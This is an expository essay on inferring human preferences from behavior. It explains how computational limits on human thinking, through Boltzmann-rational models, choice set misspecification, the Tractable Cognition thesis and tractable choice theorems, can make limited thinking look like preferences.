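# Computational Limits on Human Thought and the Inference of Human Preferences

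## How preferences are inferred from behavior, and where computation enters

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists use it to predict how people would respond to a tax or a price that nobody has tried yet. Computer scientists use it to give a machine a goal that they cannot write down. It is also central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes translating people's preferences into training data as the field's dominant technical paradigm. Chatbot developers, for instance, ask people which of two answers is better and train the chatbot to give the kind of answer people favor.

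Every method of inferring preferences from behavior assumes something about how wants turn into behavior. Each choice would reveal a preference if people always did what served them best, but often they don't, partly because thinking takes time, memory and attention. People forget options, abandon calculations halfway and fall back on habits. An observer who ignores this will sometimes mistake the effects of limited thinking for preferences. Because the limits on human thinking are partly understood, accounting for them might help tell the two apart.

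### Reward functions, policies and planners

A woman driving to work is always in some *state*, which is her position on the road plus whatever else matters, such as the traffic. Her *actions* are the turns she can take. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state, and the number is higher the more she likes the result. Time on the road lowers the reward, steep hills perhaps lower it a little, and a view of the river raises it. A route's value is the sum of the rewards along it. Her *policy*, the part an observer can hope to see, is the rule that determines what she does in each state, or how likely she is to take each action.

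In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) connect what a person likes with what she does through a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of her skill at getting what she wants and all of her forgetfulness, bad habits and false beliefs.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behavior, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in its modern form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for the easy case in which the observed behavior is optimal. Even in this case, many reward functions make the same behavior optimal. (A reward function that is zero everywhere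 makes any behavior optimal.) They proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google's researchers built a model of the road network with 200 million states and fitted a reward function to trips that people had made with Google Maps. The paper reports that the resulting routes matched travelers' actual routes more often than those of earlier methods, by about 16% for cars and 24% for two-wheelers. Agreement with what travelers did is the natural measure here, but it would never count missing a shortcut as an error if every traveler missed it too.

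### The standard model of the person

Real drivers don't behave optimally, so most work assumes that they behave almost optimally. The usual version is the *Boltzmann-rational model*, which takes its name from a formula in physics. The probability of choosing an action a is proportional to exp(β × the value of a). Written out in full, with V(a) for the value and the sum running over all the available actions a′:

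P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(a′))

The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses completely at random, and in the limit as β goes to infinity the person always takes the best action (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). In between, the person errs often when two options are nearly equal and rarely when one is much better.

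The formula is easy to run backward. With two options a and b, dividing one probability by the other makes the sum cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

V(a) − V(b) = (1/β) × ln(P(a)/P(b)).

An observer who knows how often a person chooses each option, and assumes a value for β, can calculate how much more the person values one than the other.

This formula remains the standard tool. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and a person's decision to switch a robot off. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), developers who train language models on human comparisons usually hold β fixed and so treat people's errors as uniform noise with no systematic bias.

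Economists derived the same formula in a different way and interpret it differently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how closely the economics and machine learning traditions match. In the economists' version, the chooser makes no mistakes, and her choices look random only because they depend on things she can see and the observer cannot. Machine learning researchers more often treat the randomness as error or as a built-in preference for varied behavior. These interpretations predict the same choices, so we cannot tell from how well the formula fits whether a driver on the worse road made a mistake or chose it for a reason the observer cannot see.

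### Two routes and a wrong answer

Suppose the woman has two ways to work, a main road and a shortcut, and that by her own standards the shortcut is better. On 80 mornings out of 100 it never crosses her mind and she takes the main road. On the other 20 something reminds her of it, and she takes it. A learning system sees only the record: main road 80%, shortcut 20%. With β = 1, the standard model gives

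V(main road) − V(shortcut) = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 units

in favor of the road she likes less.

The inference stays wrong for any positive β, because β affects the size of the error but not its sign. The record determines only the product of β and the gap, so the inferred gap doubles to 2.77 units at β = 0.5, halves to 0.69 at β = 2, and falls to 0.14 at β = 10.

The size of the gap matters once the system has to trade it off against something else. Suppose the system has learned elsewhere that she values each minute saved at 0.1 units, and that the shortcut saves ten minutes. Time alone then favors the shortcut by 1 unit. The system (with β = 1) still has to put the main road 1.39 units ahead overall, so it infers that she values something else about that road, such as the scenery or a feeling of safety, at 2.39 units. If she let the system plan her trips, it would keep her on the main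 road until the shortcut saved her about 24 minutes.

More mornings of the same kind make this worse. Suppose the system starts out undecided between two hypotheses, that the main road is better by 1.39 units and that the shortcut is better by 1.39 units. Each morning on the main road multiplies the odds for the main road by 4, and each morning on the shortcut divides them by 4. After ten mornings, split eight to two, the odds are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. After a hundred mornings with the same split, they are above 10³⁶ to 1. The system calculates these odds correctly, but it is wrong about which options she was choosing from.

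This happens in the sum in the Boltzmann formula, which should include only the options the person is weighing. When she considers only the main road, the sum has one term, so the probability that she takes the main road is 1 whatever she prefers, and her choice provides no information about her preferences. The system includes both roads in the sum, so it counts each of those mornings as a rejection of the shortcut. On the other twenty mornings, she took the shortcut every time.

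*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) named this kind of error and illustrated it with a shopper. The store stocks two packs of peanuts, but the shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

Data from a disruption can expose the mistake. In February 2014 a strike closed 171 of the 270 London Underground stations for at least part of two days and pushed many commuters onto routes they did not normally use. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) tracked travel cards before and after the strike and identified 6,946 commuters who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before it. By the following week, the share who had changed their journey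 was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had traveled differently during the strike than among the rest. Other ways of deciding whom the strike had affected gave differences of 1.2 to 2.8 points. Before the strike, an observer using the Boltzmann model would have inferred from the ten identical choices that every one of these commuters had a very strong preference for the old route, which would have been wrong for some of them.

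It is less clear that limited *thinking* was the cause. The effect was stronger in places where the Tube map distorts distances more, and commuters can't work out how crowded an untried line is just by thinking. Larcom and colleagues blame poor information and too little experimenting. They calculate that if the trouble of searching were the whole explanation, trying the best unexplored route for a single day would have to cost a commuter more than £380, which they find implausible. Missing knowledge and missing computation can produce the same recorded behavior, and an argument from computational limits applies directly only to the second.

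### Two places where computation enters

The Boltzmann formula takes the values V(a) as given, but a person has to work them out. The value of a turn depends on everything that may follow from it, and estimating that is the hard part of planning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that to be perfectly Boltzmann-rational, a person would have to estimate the values of actions perfectly. In the model, she evaluates every action without error and makes mistakes only when choosing. Some derivations of the formula start from scarce resources, such as one in which an agent uses resources to gather information before choosing, and these make it less odd as a model of limited thought. But Rawat and Rust note that this derivation covers only a one-shot decision, and that extending it to a sequence of choices would require the model to track how the person's beliefs change.

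Computation also limits the machine that infers the preferences. To test a candidate reward function, the machine normally has to work out how the assumed person would behave under it, which means solving her planning problem, and it has to repeat this for each new candidate. One standard method takes a number of steps per round proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The number of states grows quickly, and six quantities with ten possible levels each already make a million. Much of the Google work consists of ways to reduce this computation.

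In the argument that follows, a planner is *tractable* if a real mind could carry it out with the time and memory available. This notion has several formal versions. Tractability in this sense is separate from whether a machine can simulate the planner. A data center might easily simulate a planner that is far beyond a commuter's abilities, or a brain might effortlessly run one that nobody knows how to write as a program.

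### The argument from tractability

The case for using computational limits in preference inference can be reconstructed as four premises and a conclusion. Its parts are scattered across the literature, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come closest to making the whole case.

1. Human choices come from computation that fits within human limits.
2. Inferring preferences requires a model of the person.
3. A wrong model distorts the inferred preferences.
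4. Requiring the model to be tractable moves it toward the truth.

Therefore, tractability should constrain the model of the person.

Human choices clearly fit within human limits. This constrains models of choice because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, many decisions people face are computationally intractable to make optimally, so a model in which people make them optimally cannot be literally true.

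The need for a model of the person is nearly as well established. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that every reward-learning method embeds one. The reason, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, is that the likelihood of a policy under a given reward function depends on the planner, so it is undefined without some assumption about planners. The two routes show that distortion can happen and can reverse a preference. How severe it is in general depends on the kind of error, and there are mathematical bounds on it.

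The argument depends mostly on the remaining premise, that tractability moves the model toward the truth. A weak version of this follows from the first premise, because if the real planner is tractable, ruling out the intractable candidates cannot rule out the right one. But this doesn't guarantee that the system will choose better among the candidates that remain. "She takes whichever road comes first in the alphabet" is a very easy rule to compute but a very poor model of a driver. A perfect optimizer may require more computation than any brain could manage and still come close to what an experienced driver does on roads she knows well. To show that the model improves, the argument needs a further assumption about what the remaining candidates look like and how the system picks one.

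### Excluding, ranking and explaining

How much is missing depends on what job the constraint has to do.

The most modest use of computational limits is to exclude any model of the person that no human mind could run. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend this idea from planners to preferences themselves. They imagine someone who prefers road networks on which a salesperson could visit every town within a certain cost. A person could hold such a preference, but checking whether a given network satisfies it would generally take a great deal of computation, and they take this to make such preferences less plausible as descriptions of what people want. Exclusion does not rule out the model that gets the preference of the woman driving to work backward. Comparing two known values is trivial, and there are fast, well-known methods even for finding the best path across a whole mapped city.

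*Ranking* goes further and treats a planner as less likely the more computation it demands. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe ways to build this into a learning system as prior probabilities over thinking time and over the complexity of what a person keeps in mind. In the route example, let c be the share of mornings on which the shortcut comes to mind and d the amount by which she values it above the main road. Then

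P(shortcut) = c / (1 + exp(−β·d)).

With β = 1, if she considers the shortcut every morning (c = 1), a 20% share means that d = −1.39, the standard answer. If she considers it on 40% of mornings, then d = 0 and she has no preference. If she considers it on only one morning in four, then d = +1.39, and she prefers the shortcut by as much as the standard model says she prefers the main road. All three explanations fit the record equally well. Weighing both roads one morning in four takes less thought than weighing them daily, so ranking hypotheses by how little computation they require favors the shortcut hypothesis, which is the right direction here. But if the system starts by giving that hypothesis three times the weight of the standard one, the odds between them will be three to one after ten mornings and still three to one after ten thousand, because they come entirely from the prior and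 the record can't test them. Favoring planners that use little computation can also go too far, because the one that uses the least sends her down the main road by habit, whatever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a much more general result of this kind for ranking by simplicity.

The third job is to *explain* a particular error by deriving it from a particular limit. Ho and Griffiths (2021) describe the appeal of this approach in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*. The assumption that people are rational applies to any situation but is false. Long lists of known biases are more accurate, but it is hard to know which bias will dominate in a setting nobody has studied. A theory that derived the biases from the time and effort that thinking takes might be accurate and also carry over to new settings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work that explains habits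 this way, as a means of avoiding laborious planning when time is short.

Explanation is the most demanding task because it requires specifying which computation the person skipped and why. New observations can then contradict the explanation. If the woman takes the main road because the shortcut seldom comes to mind, a sign at the turnoff should change her route. If she takes the main road for its view, the sign should make no difference.

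## What it means for a model of the mind to be tractable

To exclude planners that no mind could run, an observer must first identify them, and a rule's apparent complexity is a poor guide. Computer scientists instead look at how fast the amount of work grows as the problem gets bigger.

### Choosing a pizza

*Cognition and Intractability*, by van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues, introduces the subject with a customer who can order a pizza with any combination of the toppings on the menu. Each topping is either on or off, so n toppings make 2ⁿ possible pizzas, counting the plain one. Suppose she considers every pizza and picks the one she likes best. With 20 toppings there are 1,048,576 pizzas, and at one per second she needs about twelve days. With 40 toppings there are about 1.1 trillion, and she needs some 35,000 years.

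Thinking faster hardly helps. At the book's assumed rate of a hundred pizzas per second, considering every combination of 40 toppings would still take three and a half centuries. Each extra topping doubles the work, so a brain a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more toppings in the same time.

She could avoid the search if the value of a pizza were the sum of the values of its toppings. She would go down the menu once, adding each topping she likes and skipping the rest, which takes 40 steps for 40 toppings. But then she gets everything she likes on one pizza, including toppings that taste bad together. Suppose ham is worth 3 to her, pineapple 2 and olives 1, and that pineapple and olives together lower the pizza's value by 4. Adding everything gives 3 + 2 + 1 − 4 = 2, while ham and pineapple alone would be worth 5.

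So the model needs interactions. The simplest version gives every pair of toppings a bonus or a penalty:

value of a pizza = sum of the values of its toppings + sum of the bonuses and penalties for its pairs

With 40 toppings, 820 numbers describe her tastes completely (40 for the single toppings and 780 for the pairs). But finding the best pizza from those numbers is *NP-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a generally fast method.

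In preference inference, the 820 numbers are called her reward function, and the rule that turns them into an order is called her planner. Whether the planner is tractable depends on which reward functions it has to handle. The rule "pick the best pizza" takes 40 steps if no toppings interact, but could take far longer than a lifetime if they all do.

### The Tractable Cognition thesis

The *Tractable Cognition thesis* is the claim that human mental capacities consist only of functions that a mind could compute with a realistic amount of time and memory. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij set it out in detail in *Tractable Cognition* (2003) and returned to it in a 2008 article. A function here is a pairing of inputs with outputs, such as pairing a menu and a person's tastes with the order they place. Cognitive scientists usually follow David Marr in distinguishing the function a mind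 computes, the step-by-step procedure, or *algorithm*, it uses to compute that function, and the way the brain physically carries out the procedure.

The thesis is about the function, which makes it stronger than it may sound. If a function is intractable, every algorithm for computing it is too slow, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Most researchers who have used the thesis count a function as tractable if some algorithm computes it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Van Rooij calls this version the P-Cognition thesis. At 100 steps per second, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 25 seconds for an input of size 50, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 360,000 years.

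One advantage of this definition is that it doesn't require knowing what kind of computer the brain is. Computer scientists widely accept that realistic machines, whether serial or parallel, differ at most polynomially in the time they need to compute a function. A function that is intractable for one of them is therefore intractable for the others.

Proving directly that a problem has no fast algorithm is very difficult, so the evidence is usually indirect. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Almost all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, an assumption they write as P ≠ NP. The results in the rest of this section depend on this assumption or similar ones.

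### Why van Rooij prefers another version

Van Rooij considers polynomial time too strict a standard. It excludes every exponential-time algorithm, even when the exponential part of the running time depends on a small quantity, so it may lead psychologists to reject true theories.

Suppose the menu has 40 toppings, but every good or bad pairing involves at least one of the same five. The customer can go through the 2⁵ = 32 ways of including or leaving out those five. For each combination, the other 35 toppings no longer affect one another, so she can go down the menu once and add each one that improves the pizza. At one step per topping, this takes 32 × 40 = 1,280 steps and always finds the best of the 1.1 trillion possible pizzas.

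In general the procedure takes 2ᵏ × n steps, where n is the number of toppings on the menu and k is the number of troublesome ones. Doubling the menu from 40 toppings to 80 doubles the number of steps from 1,280 to 2,560, but keeping the menu at 40 and doubling the troublesome toppings from five to ten multiplies the steps by 32, to 40,960.

A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm solves it in at most about f(k) × nᶜ steps, where n is the size of the input and k is a feature of the input (the parameter). The function f can grow arbitrarily fast, but c is a constant that does not depend on k. Under van Rooij's FPT-Cognition thesis, a function is tractable if it has an algorithm like this for parameters that are small in the situations people face.

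It matters that the exponent on n does not depend on k. An algorithm that takes nᵏ steps is polynomial for any fixed k, but with n = 40 toppings and k = 5 it takes 102,400,000 steps.

A small k doesn't make every problem easy, either. Imagine a party at which some pairs of guests are quarreling, and a host who wants to end all the quarrels by sending home at most k people. At least one person in each quarrel has to go, so she picks a quarrel and considers sending home each of the two. In each case she picks a remaining quarrel and does the same, until she has sent k people home. There are at most 2ᵏ sequences of choices to try, so the problem, which computer scientists call Vertex Cover, is fixed-parameter tractable. (The same method would find the five troublesome toppings if the customer didn't already know which they were.) Now suppose the host wants to choose k guests so that everyone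 else is friends with at least one of them. This problem, called Dominating Set, almost certainly isn't fixed-parameter tractable, even though it looks very similar.

*Tractability and the computational mind* (Szymanik and Verbrugge, 2018) gives an example closer to the commuter's situation. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, but the answer is obvious when all the cities lie on a circle, and the problem stays manageable when only a few lie inside it.

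The more lenient version requires someone to show that the parameter is small. In the pizza example, k = 5 is a claim about the customer's tastes, so an observer who assumes k = 5 to make her planner tractable has already assumed something about the reward function he was trying to infer.

### Which models are hard

Many standard models in cognitive science are intractable in their general form. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2010) lists examples from planning, reasoning, decision-making, vision, analogy and language. The pizza model with pairwise interactions is a simple case from decision-making.

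Planning is easy if the input is a full list of states, but hard in general if the planner has to work the states out from a short description, which is probably closer to what a person starts with. The fast methods for finding a route across a mapped city take time polynomial in the number of states, but that number is exponential in the number of quantities that describe a situation.

Bayesian inference, or updating beliefs by the rules of probability, is hard too. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) cites proofs that computing the probabilities exactly is NP-hard in general, and so is finding the most probable explanation of the evidence.

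Choosing the best action can be hard even when there are few options. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) studies a person who knows how a piece of evidence came about but has no table of how likely it was under each hypothesis. A regulator might be in this position if she understands how a drug's safety, the design of the trial and the laboratory's procedures combine to produce a test result. Liu proved that always choosing the best action is intractable unless one action is best whichever hypothesis is true. This holds even with a small, fixed set of actions and hypotheses and only two possible results. The evidence can leave the regulator so close to the point where her best decision changes that working out which side she is on takes an enormous calculation.

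Researchers have often cited intractability as an argument against rival schools. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, for example, argued that psychologists should abandon logic-based models of everyday reasoning because checking a set of beliefs for consistency is NP-hard. They preferred Bayesian models, which have the same problem. *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing* (van Rooij, 2015) attributes intractability to generality. A framework flexible enough to describe many kinds of situation will usually include some that are too hard for anyone.

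### The objection that everyday cases are easy

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard even if nearly all the cases people meet are easy. It is then unclear why the problem's NP-hardness should matter to a psychologist.

Van Rooij replies that if the hard cases never come up, people are solving a narrower problem than the model describes, and the model should describe that problem instead. She adds that the average case is often little better than the worst. Finding a number in a list of n takes n looks at worst and n/2 on average. Searching all the subsets of n things takes 2ⁿ steps at worst and half that on average, which would cut the customer's 35,000 years to 17,500. She grants that the average case can be much easier when some inputs are far more common than others, but psychologists rarely know how common each input is, and trying to account for this makes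 the analysis much harder.

She accepts the objection that everyday inputs are small where it is true, since the size of the whole input can then serve as the small parameter. Szymanik and Verbrugge defend the usual assumption of unlimited input size as an idealization, like point masses in Newton's physics, and say that any cutoff would be arbitrary.

Van Rooij recounts a dispute about vision that shows how a model's tractability can depend on which part of its input is large. Tsotsos had proved that a model of visual matching is NP-hard. In the model, the visual system looks for any subset of an image's pixels that matches a target well enough. Tsotsos concluded that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Kube then described an algorithm whose running time grows with the largest brightness value times the square of the number of pixels. So the problem is hard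 only if brightness can take enormous values, and a large number of pixels alone does not make it hard.

A worst-case theorem alone does not count against a model of one customer with one menu. This objection therefore remains fairly strong for preference inference, because the model in which she compares every pizza may predict her orders well when the menu is short.

### The objection that people approximate

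Perhaps people find answers that are only close to the best one. For many problems, this is no easier than finding the best answer.

Suppose a fast method always produced a pizza that differed from the best one by at most two toppings. With 40 toppings, only 821 pizzas are that close to any given pizza: the pizza itself, 40 that differ by one topping and 780 that differ by two. The customer could then find the best pizza quickly by running the method and comparing the 821 pizzas close to its answer, which NP-hardness rules out. In the 2010 paper, van Rooij and colleagues prove this for any fixed number of differences and for every NP-hard problem in which it is easy to list the nearby answers and recognize the best of them.

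An approximate answer can also be close in the sense that it is nearly as good as the best one, or that it is right with high probability. Some hard problems do become tractable under one of these definitions, but van Rooij and colleagues regard them as exceptions and put the burden of proof on whoever appeals to approximation. Approximating the probabilities in Bayesian inference, for example, is NP-hard, as is computing them exactly. Knowing that a choice is nearly as good as the best one would also be of limited help to an observer. Two pizzas can be almost equally good but share few toppings, and the observer sees the toppings, not how much the customer enjoys them.

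Liu found a similarly sharp boundary. If the regulator's choice has to be reasonably good after every possible test result, she cannot, in polynomial time and without randomizing, guarantee more than she could by ignoring the result. Sampling works if she only needs to do well most of the time and there are not too many possible results. Approximation helps in that case because the problem is already restricted.

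### The objection that people use heuristics

A *heuristic* is a fast method that does not always give the right answer. Many psychologists keep an intractable model as their account of what people compute, and say that people use heuristics to compute it.

Van Rooij and colleagues object that the two parts of this account contradict each other. On the menu of ham, pineapple and olives, the optimizing model predicts that the customer will order ham and pineapple, while the add-everything heuristic predicts that she will order all three, so at least one of the predictions must be wrong.

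A fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem must fail on infinitely many inputs. If it failed on only finitely many, someone could store the right answers to those in a table and check it first, which would give a fast exact method. The failures might still be rare among the menus people see.

A collection of heuristics does no better. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer proposes that people have a toolbox of simple rules, each suited to different circumstances. Suppose that for every menu, at least one of ten fast rules produced the best pizza. The customer could run all ten and keep the best result, which would again give her a fast exact method, and an intractable problem has none. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) that the toolbox theory only moves the intractable problem from the person to evolution,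 as does resource rationality (the idea that people make the best use of limited computation).

Settling for "good enough" can also be hard. Suppose the best pizza is worth some whole number between 0 and 1,000, and the customer asks only whether any pizza is worth at least a given amount. Ten such questions, each halving the remaining range, would reveal the value of the best pizza. Finding that value is hard, so at least some of these questions must be hard too. A customer with low standards may have less trouble, but then the modeler has to specify how low those standards are.

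People may still take shortcuts, but a psychologist who believes they use a particular shortcut should make it the theory. The same advice applies to inferring preferences. If the customer adds everything she likes, an observer should work out how likely her order is under that rule, without considering which pizza is best.

### The objection that people only act "as if"

Economists often say that people merely act as if they had calculated the best choice. Chater and Oaksford defend rational models of the mind in a similar way, with an analogy from Marr. Aerodynamics helps explain how birds fly, even though birds know nothing about it.

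Van Rooij and colleagues consider five things that "as if" might mean, including heuristics and approximation. It might also mean that the brain reaches the answer by some physical process other than computation. Some researchers have claimed that soap bubbles and folding proteins solve NP-hard problems this way, but the claims have not held up. If the calculation is unconscious, it is no easier, because NP-hardness applies to every algorithm.

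The remaining possibility is that evolution or learning computed the answers in advance, but the brain would then have to store them. A table of the best pizza for every menu a restaurant could make from 40 toppings would have 1.1 trillion entries, and it would be out of date as soon as the customer's tastes changed.

They accept one sense of "as if". People might compute a restricted, tractable version of an intractable model, and so match the full model throughout the normal range of situations but depart from it outside that range, just as birds fly well in normal weather but fail in a violent enough storm.

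This is a large concession, because an observer mostly sees people in normal situations, where the two versions make the same predictions. He would therefore infer the same preferences from either. The difference matters only when he has to interpret choices outside that range, such as an order from a long menu full of clashing toppings.

### Revising a model and choosing among the rest

An intractability result is a good reason to reject a model in its general form, but not usually a reason to abandon the approach behind it. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend looking for limits on the inputs that plausibly hold in normal conditions and checking whether the model is tractable within them. If no such limits turn up, the modeler should revise the assumptions about the person's goals or environment. The pairwise pizza model might be right about every menu the customer will ever see, and be intractable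 only because it also covers menus that would be too hard for anyone.

Tractability is a weak guide to what people find easy. Szymanik and Verbrugge discuss turn-based games in which two players have to anticipate each other. Working backward from the end of the game solves them in polynomial time, yet untrained adults often play them badly, and eye-tracking suggests they reason forward and backtrack instead. Keeping track of who believes what in a story is intractable in general, but children can do simple versions from about the age of four.

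There is even some evidence against preferring tractable models. Szymanik and Verbrugge describe a study by Piantadosi and colleagues (2016) that compared logical languages in which people might represent categories. Some intractable languages fitted people's responses better than a tractable one did. Szymanik and Verbrugge consider the question open, because the comparison left out other tractable languages.

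Tractable models can also lead an observer to very different conclusions about what a person wants. Suppose the customer sees ham, pineapple and olives on the menu, in that order, and asks for ham and pineapple. If she picks the best combination, olives would have made this pizza worse, either because she dislikes them or because they clash with something else on it. If she adds everything she likes, she doesn't like olives. If she always takes the first two toppings on the menu, the observer learns nothing about her tastes from her order. The last two rules are tractable on any menu, and the first is tractable as long as few toppings cause trouble, so the Tractable Cognition thesis gives the observer no reason to choose one over another.

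## Choices that look like preferences but may reflect limited computation

Assuming only that a person's planning is tractable leaves an observer with too many candidate planners. Economists usually also assume that a person's choices are consistent enough to come from a single *utility function* (their term for a reward function). Together, these assumptions are surprisingly restrictive, and they suggest that some stable patterns in people's choices come from how they simplify large problems. An observer could easily mistake these patterns for tastes.

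### Consistent choices that a mind could compute

In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) studied people who make many decisions at once, such as an investor with dozens of assets. Each decision is a choice between *lotteries*, options whose payoffs depend on chance. A *menu* lists the lotteries on offer in every decision, and a person's *choice rule* determines what she picks from each possible menu.

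Camara calls a choice rule rational if it maximizes expected utility for some continuous utility function. A person following such a rule always picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. His tractability axiom requires that some algorithm find her choice from any menu in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description. As with the pizza toppings, n decisions with two options each are quick to list but make 2ⁿ combinations, so trying them all would take more than polynomial time.

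Suppose also that the decisions are interchangeable, as when a dollar from one asset is as good as a dollar from another. Camara proved that, if P ≠ NP, a choice rule that is both rational and tractable must come from a utility function of the form

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

where xᵢ is the outcome of decision i. Such a function is called *additively separable*. A person who has one loses nothing by making each decision as if the others did not exist, a habit known as *narrow choice bracketing*.

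The pizza with clashing toppings was one case in which interactions make a problem hard. Camara's theorem covers every kind of interaction between interchangeable decisions, if the choices involve risk. Without risk, a person who always prefers more to less could choose optimally by taking the larger amount in each decision.

A variation on one of his examples shows how risk can make the best choice in one decision depend on another. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time will be flipped once. A woman can choose a ticket that wins an apple on heads or one that wins an apple on tails, and she has the same choice for an orange. She can eat only one fruit before the other spoils, so a second is worth nothing to her. If she takes heads for one fruit and tails for the other, she is certain to win one. If she considers each fruit separately, she chooses heads both times because it is slightly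 more likely, and she has a 49% chance of getting nothing.

An observer who assumes that she considered the tickets together will misread her choice of two heads tickets. Suppose the first fruit is worth 1 to her and a second is worth w. Two heads tickets are then worth 0.51 × (1 + w), and a mixed pair is worth 1. Because she chose two heads tickets, the observer infers that 0.51 × (1 + w) is at least 1, so w is at least 0.96. He concludes that she values a second fruit almost as much as the first, though she has no use for it.

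She could easily find the mixed pair if she looked for it. But suppose there are 40 fruits, again with two tickets for each. Instead of a coin toss, there are hundreds of equally likely events, and two of the 80 tickets win in each. She now wants to choose one ticket for each fruit so that the fewest events leave her without a winner. There are about 1.1 trillion possible sets, and a fast general method for finding the best one would also solve the standard NP-hard problem of meeting as many "either this or that" conditions as possible.

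If an investor cares only about her total income, additive separability makes her utility linear in income, so she is indifferent to risk. The theorem therefore implies that, unless P = NP, an investor whose choices show that she dislikes risk to her total income cannot be maximizing expected utility on every menu.

When decisions aren't interchangeable, some can interact without making the best choice hard to compute. The city a woman lives in affects how much she wants gasoline, snow boots and swimsuits, but her desire for each product may not depend on which others she buys. In that case, she can plan her purchases for each city, one product at a time, and then choose the city with the best plan. With ten cities and 40 products, each of which she either buys or leaves, this takes 800 evaluations and a comparison of ten plans. Trying every combination would take about 11 trillion evaluations.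 Camara calls this kind of step-by-step procedure *dynamic choice bracketing*.

His general condition, *Hadwiger separability*, limits how densely decisions can interact. The decisions can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each decision and a line between any two that interact. Deleting dots, or merging two that share a line, can reduce the graph to one in which every dot is joined to every other. The largest number of dots such a reduced graph can have must grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. In the city example, it doesn't grow with the number of products. Camara proved, under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that any rational, tractable choice rule comes from a utility function that meets this condition.

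These theorems show that people who don't bracket their choices must sometimes fail to maximize expected utility. They don't show that people do bracket, and the failures might be rare. Camara discusses this objection in *Tractable Choice*, a short 2023 essay, by imagining an algorithm that solves 99% of menus in a minute and the rest in a year. A person who runs it for a minute and then settles for something worse if it hasn't finished has a tractable choice rule, but not a rational one, because the standard definition requires the best choice every time. Camara says the objection is really to that definition. His reply defends the mathematics, but it also weakens what the theorems imply for preference inference. They don't rule out a person whose choices are optimal 99% of the time, and an observer could learn a great deal from those choices.

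### When inconsistent choices serve a person better

Someone whose real objective is intractable can't maximize it on every menu. She could still behave consistently by maximizing an easier utility function, or she could aim for choices that are reasonably good by her own standards. Camara proved that for many objectives she can't do both.

A menu adapted from his proof shows how hard consistency can be. A woman's enjoyment of money is the square root of her total winnings, so each extra dollar adds less than the last. Someone will draw one ball from a box of balls numbered 1 to 102, and before the draw she makes 100 decisions. In the first, she chooses between a ticket that pays $1 if ball 1 is drawn and a ticket that pays $1 if either ball 101 or ball 102 is drawn. In the second, ball 2 takes the place of ball 1, and so on up to ball 100.

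If she brackets narrowly, she takes the pair ticket every time, because it wins twice as often. She then has a 2-in-102 chance of winning $100, and her expected enjoyment is (2/102) × √100, or about 0.20.

Suppose instead that she makes the decisions in order, taking account of the tickets she already holds but ignoring the decisions still to come. Computer scientists call this a *greedy* algorithm. She takes the pair ticket first. A second pair ticket would add √2 − 1, or about 0.41, to her enjoyment if either of its two balls came up, for an expected gain of 0.83/102. A ticket on ball 2 would add 1 if that ball came up, for an expected gain of 1/102, so she takes that instead. The same reasoning applies to all the later decisions. She ends up winning $1 on 101 of the 102 balls, for an expected enjoyment of 0.99, which is the highest possible on this menu and about five times what narrow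 bracketing gave her.

With 10,000 decisions of this kind, narrow bracketing would yield only about 2% of the best result. In general, Camara proved that as the number of decisions grows, no choice rule that is both tractable and rational can guarantee her any fixed share of the best achievable result. The greedy algorithm always guarantees at least half. But its choices don't maximize expected utility for any continuous utility function, so to an outside observer she would look irrational. (The proof assumes something slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.)

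This is a problem for anyone who treats consistency as evidence that choices reveal what a person wants. If the woman brackets narrowly, the observer can fit a utility function to her choices perfectly, but it won't be hers, because it gives no weight to whether her tickets all win on the same ball or on different ones, which matters a great deal to her. If she uses the greedy algorithm, no utility function will fit all her choices exactly, and the observer has to model her procedure, including the order of her decisions, to learn what she wants.

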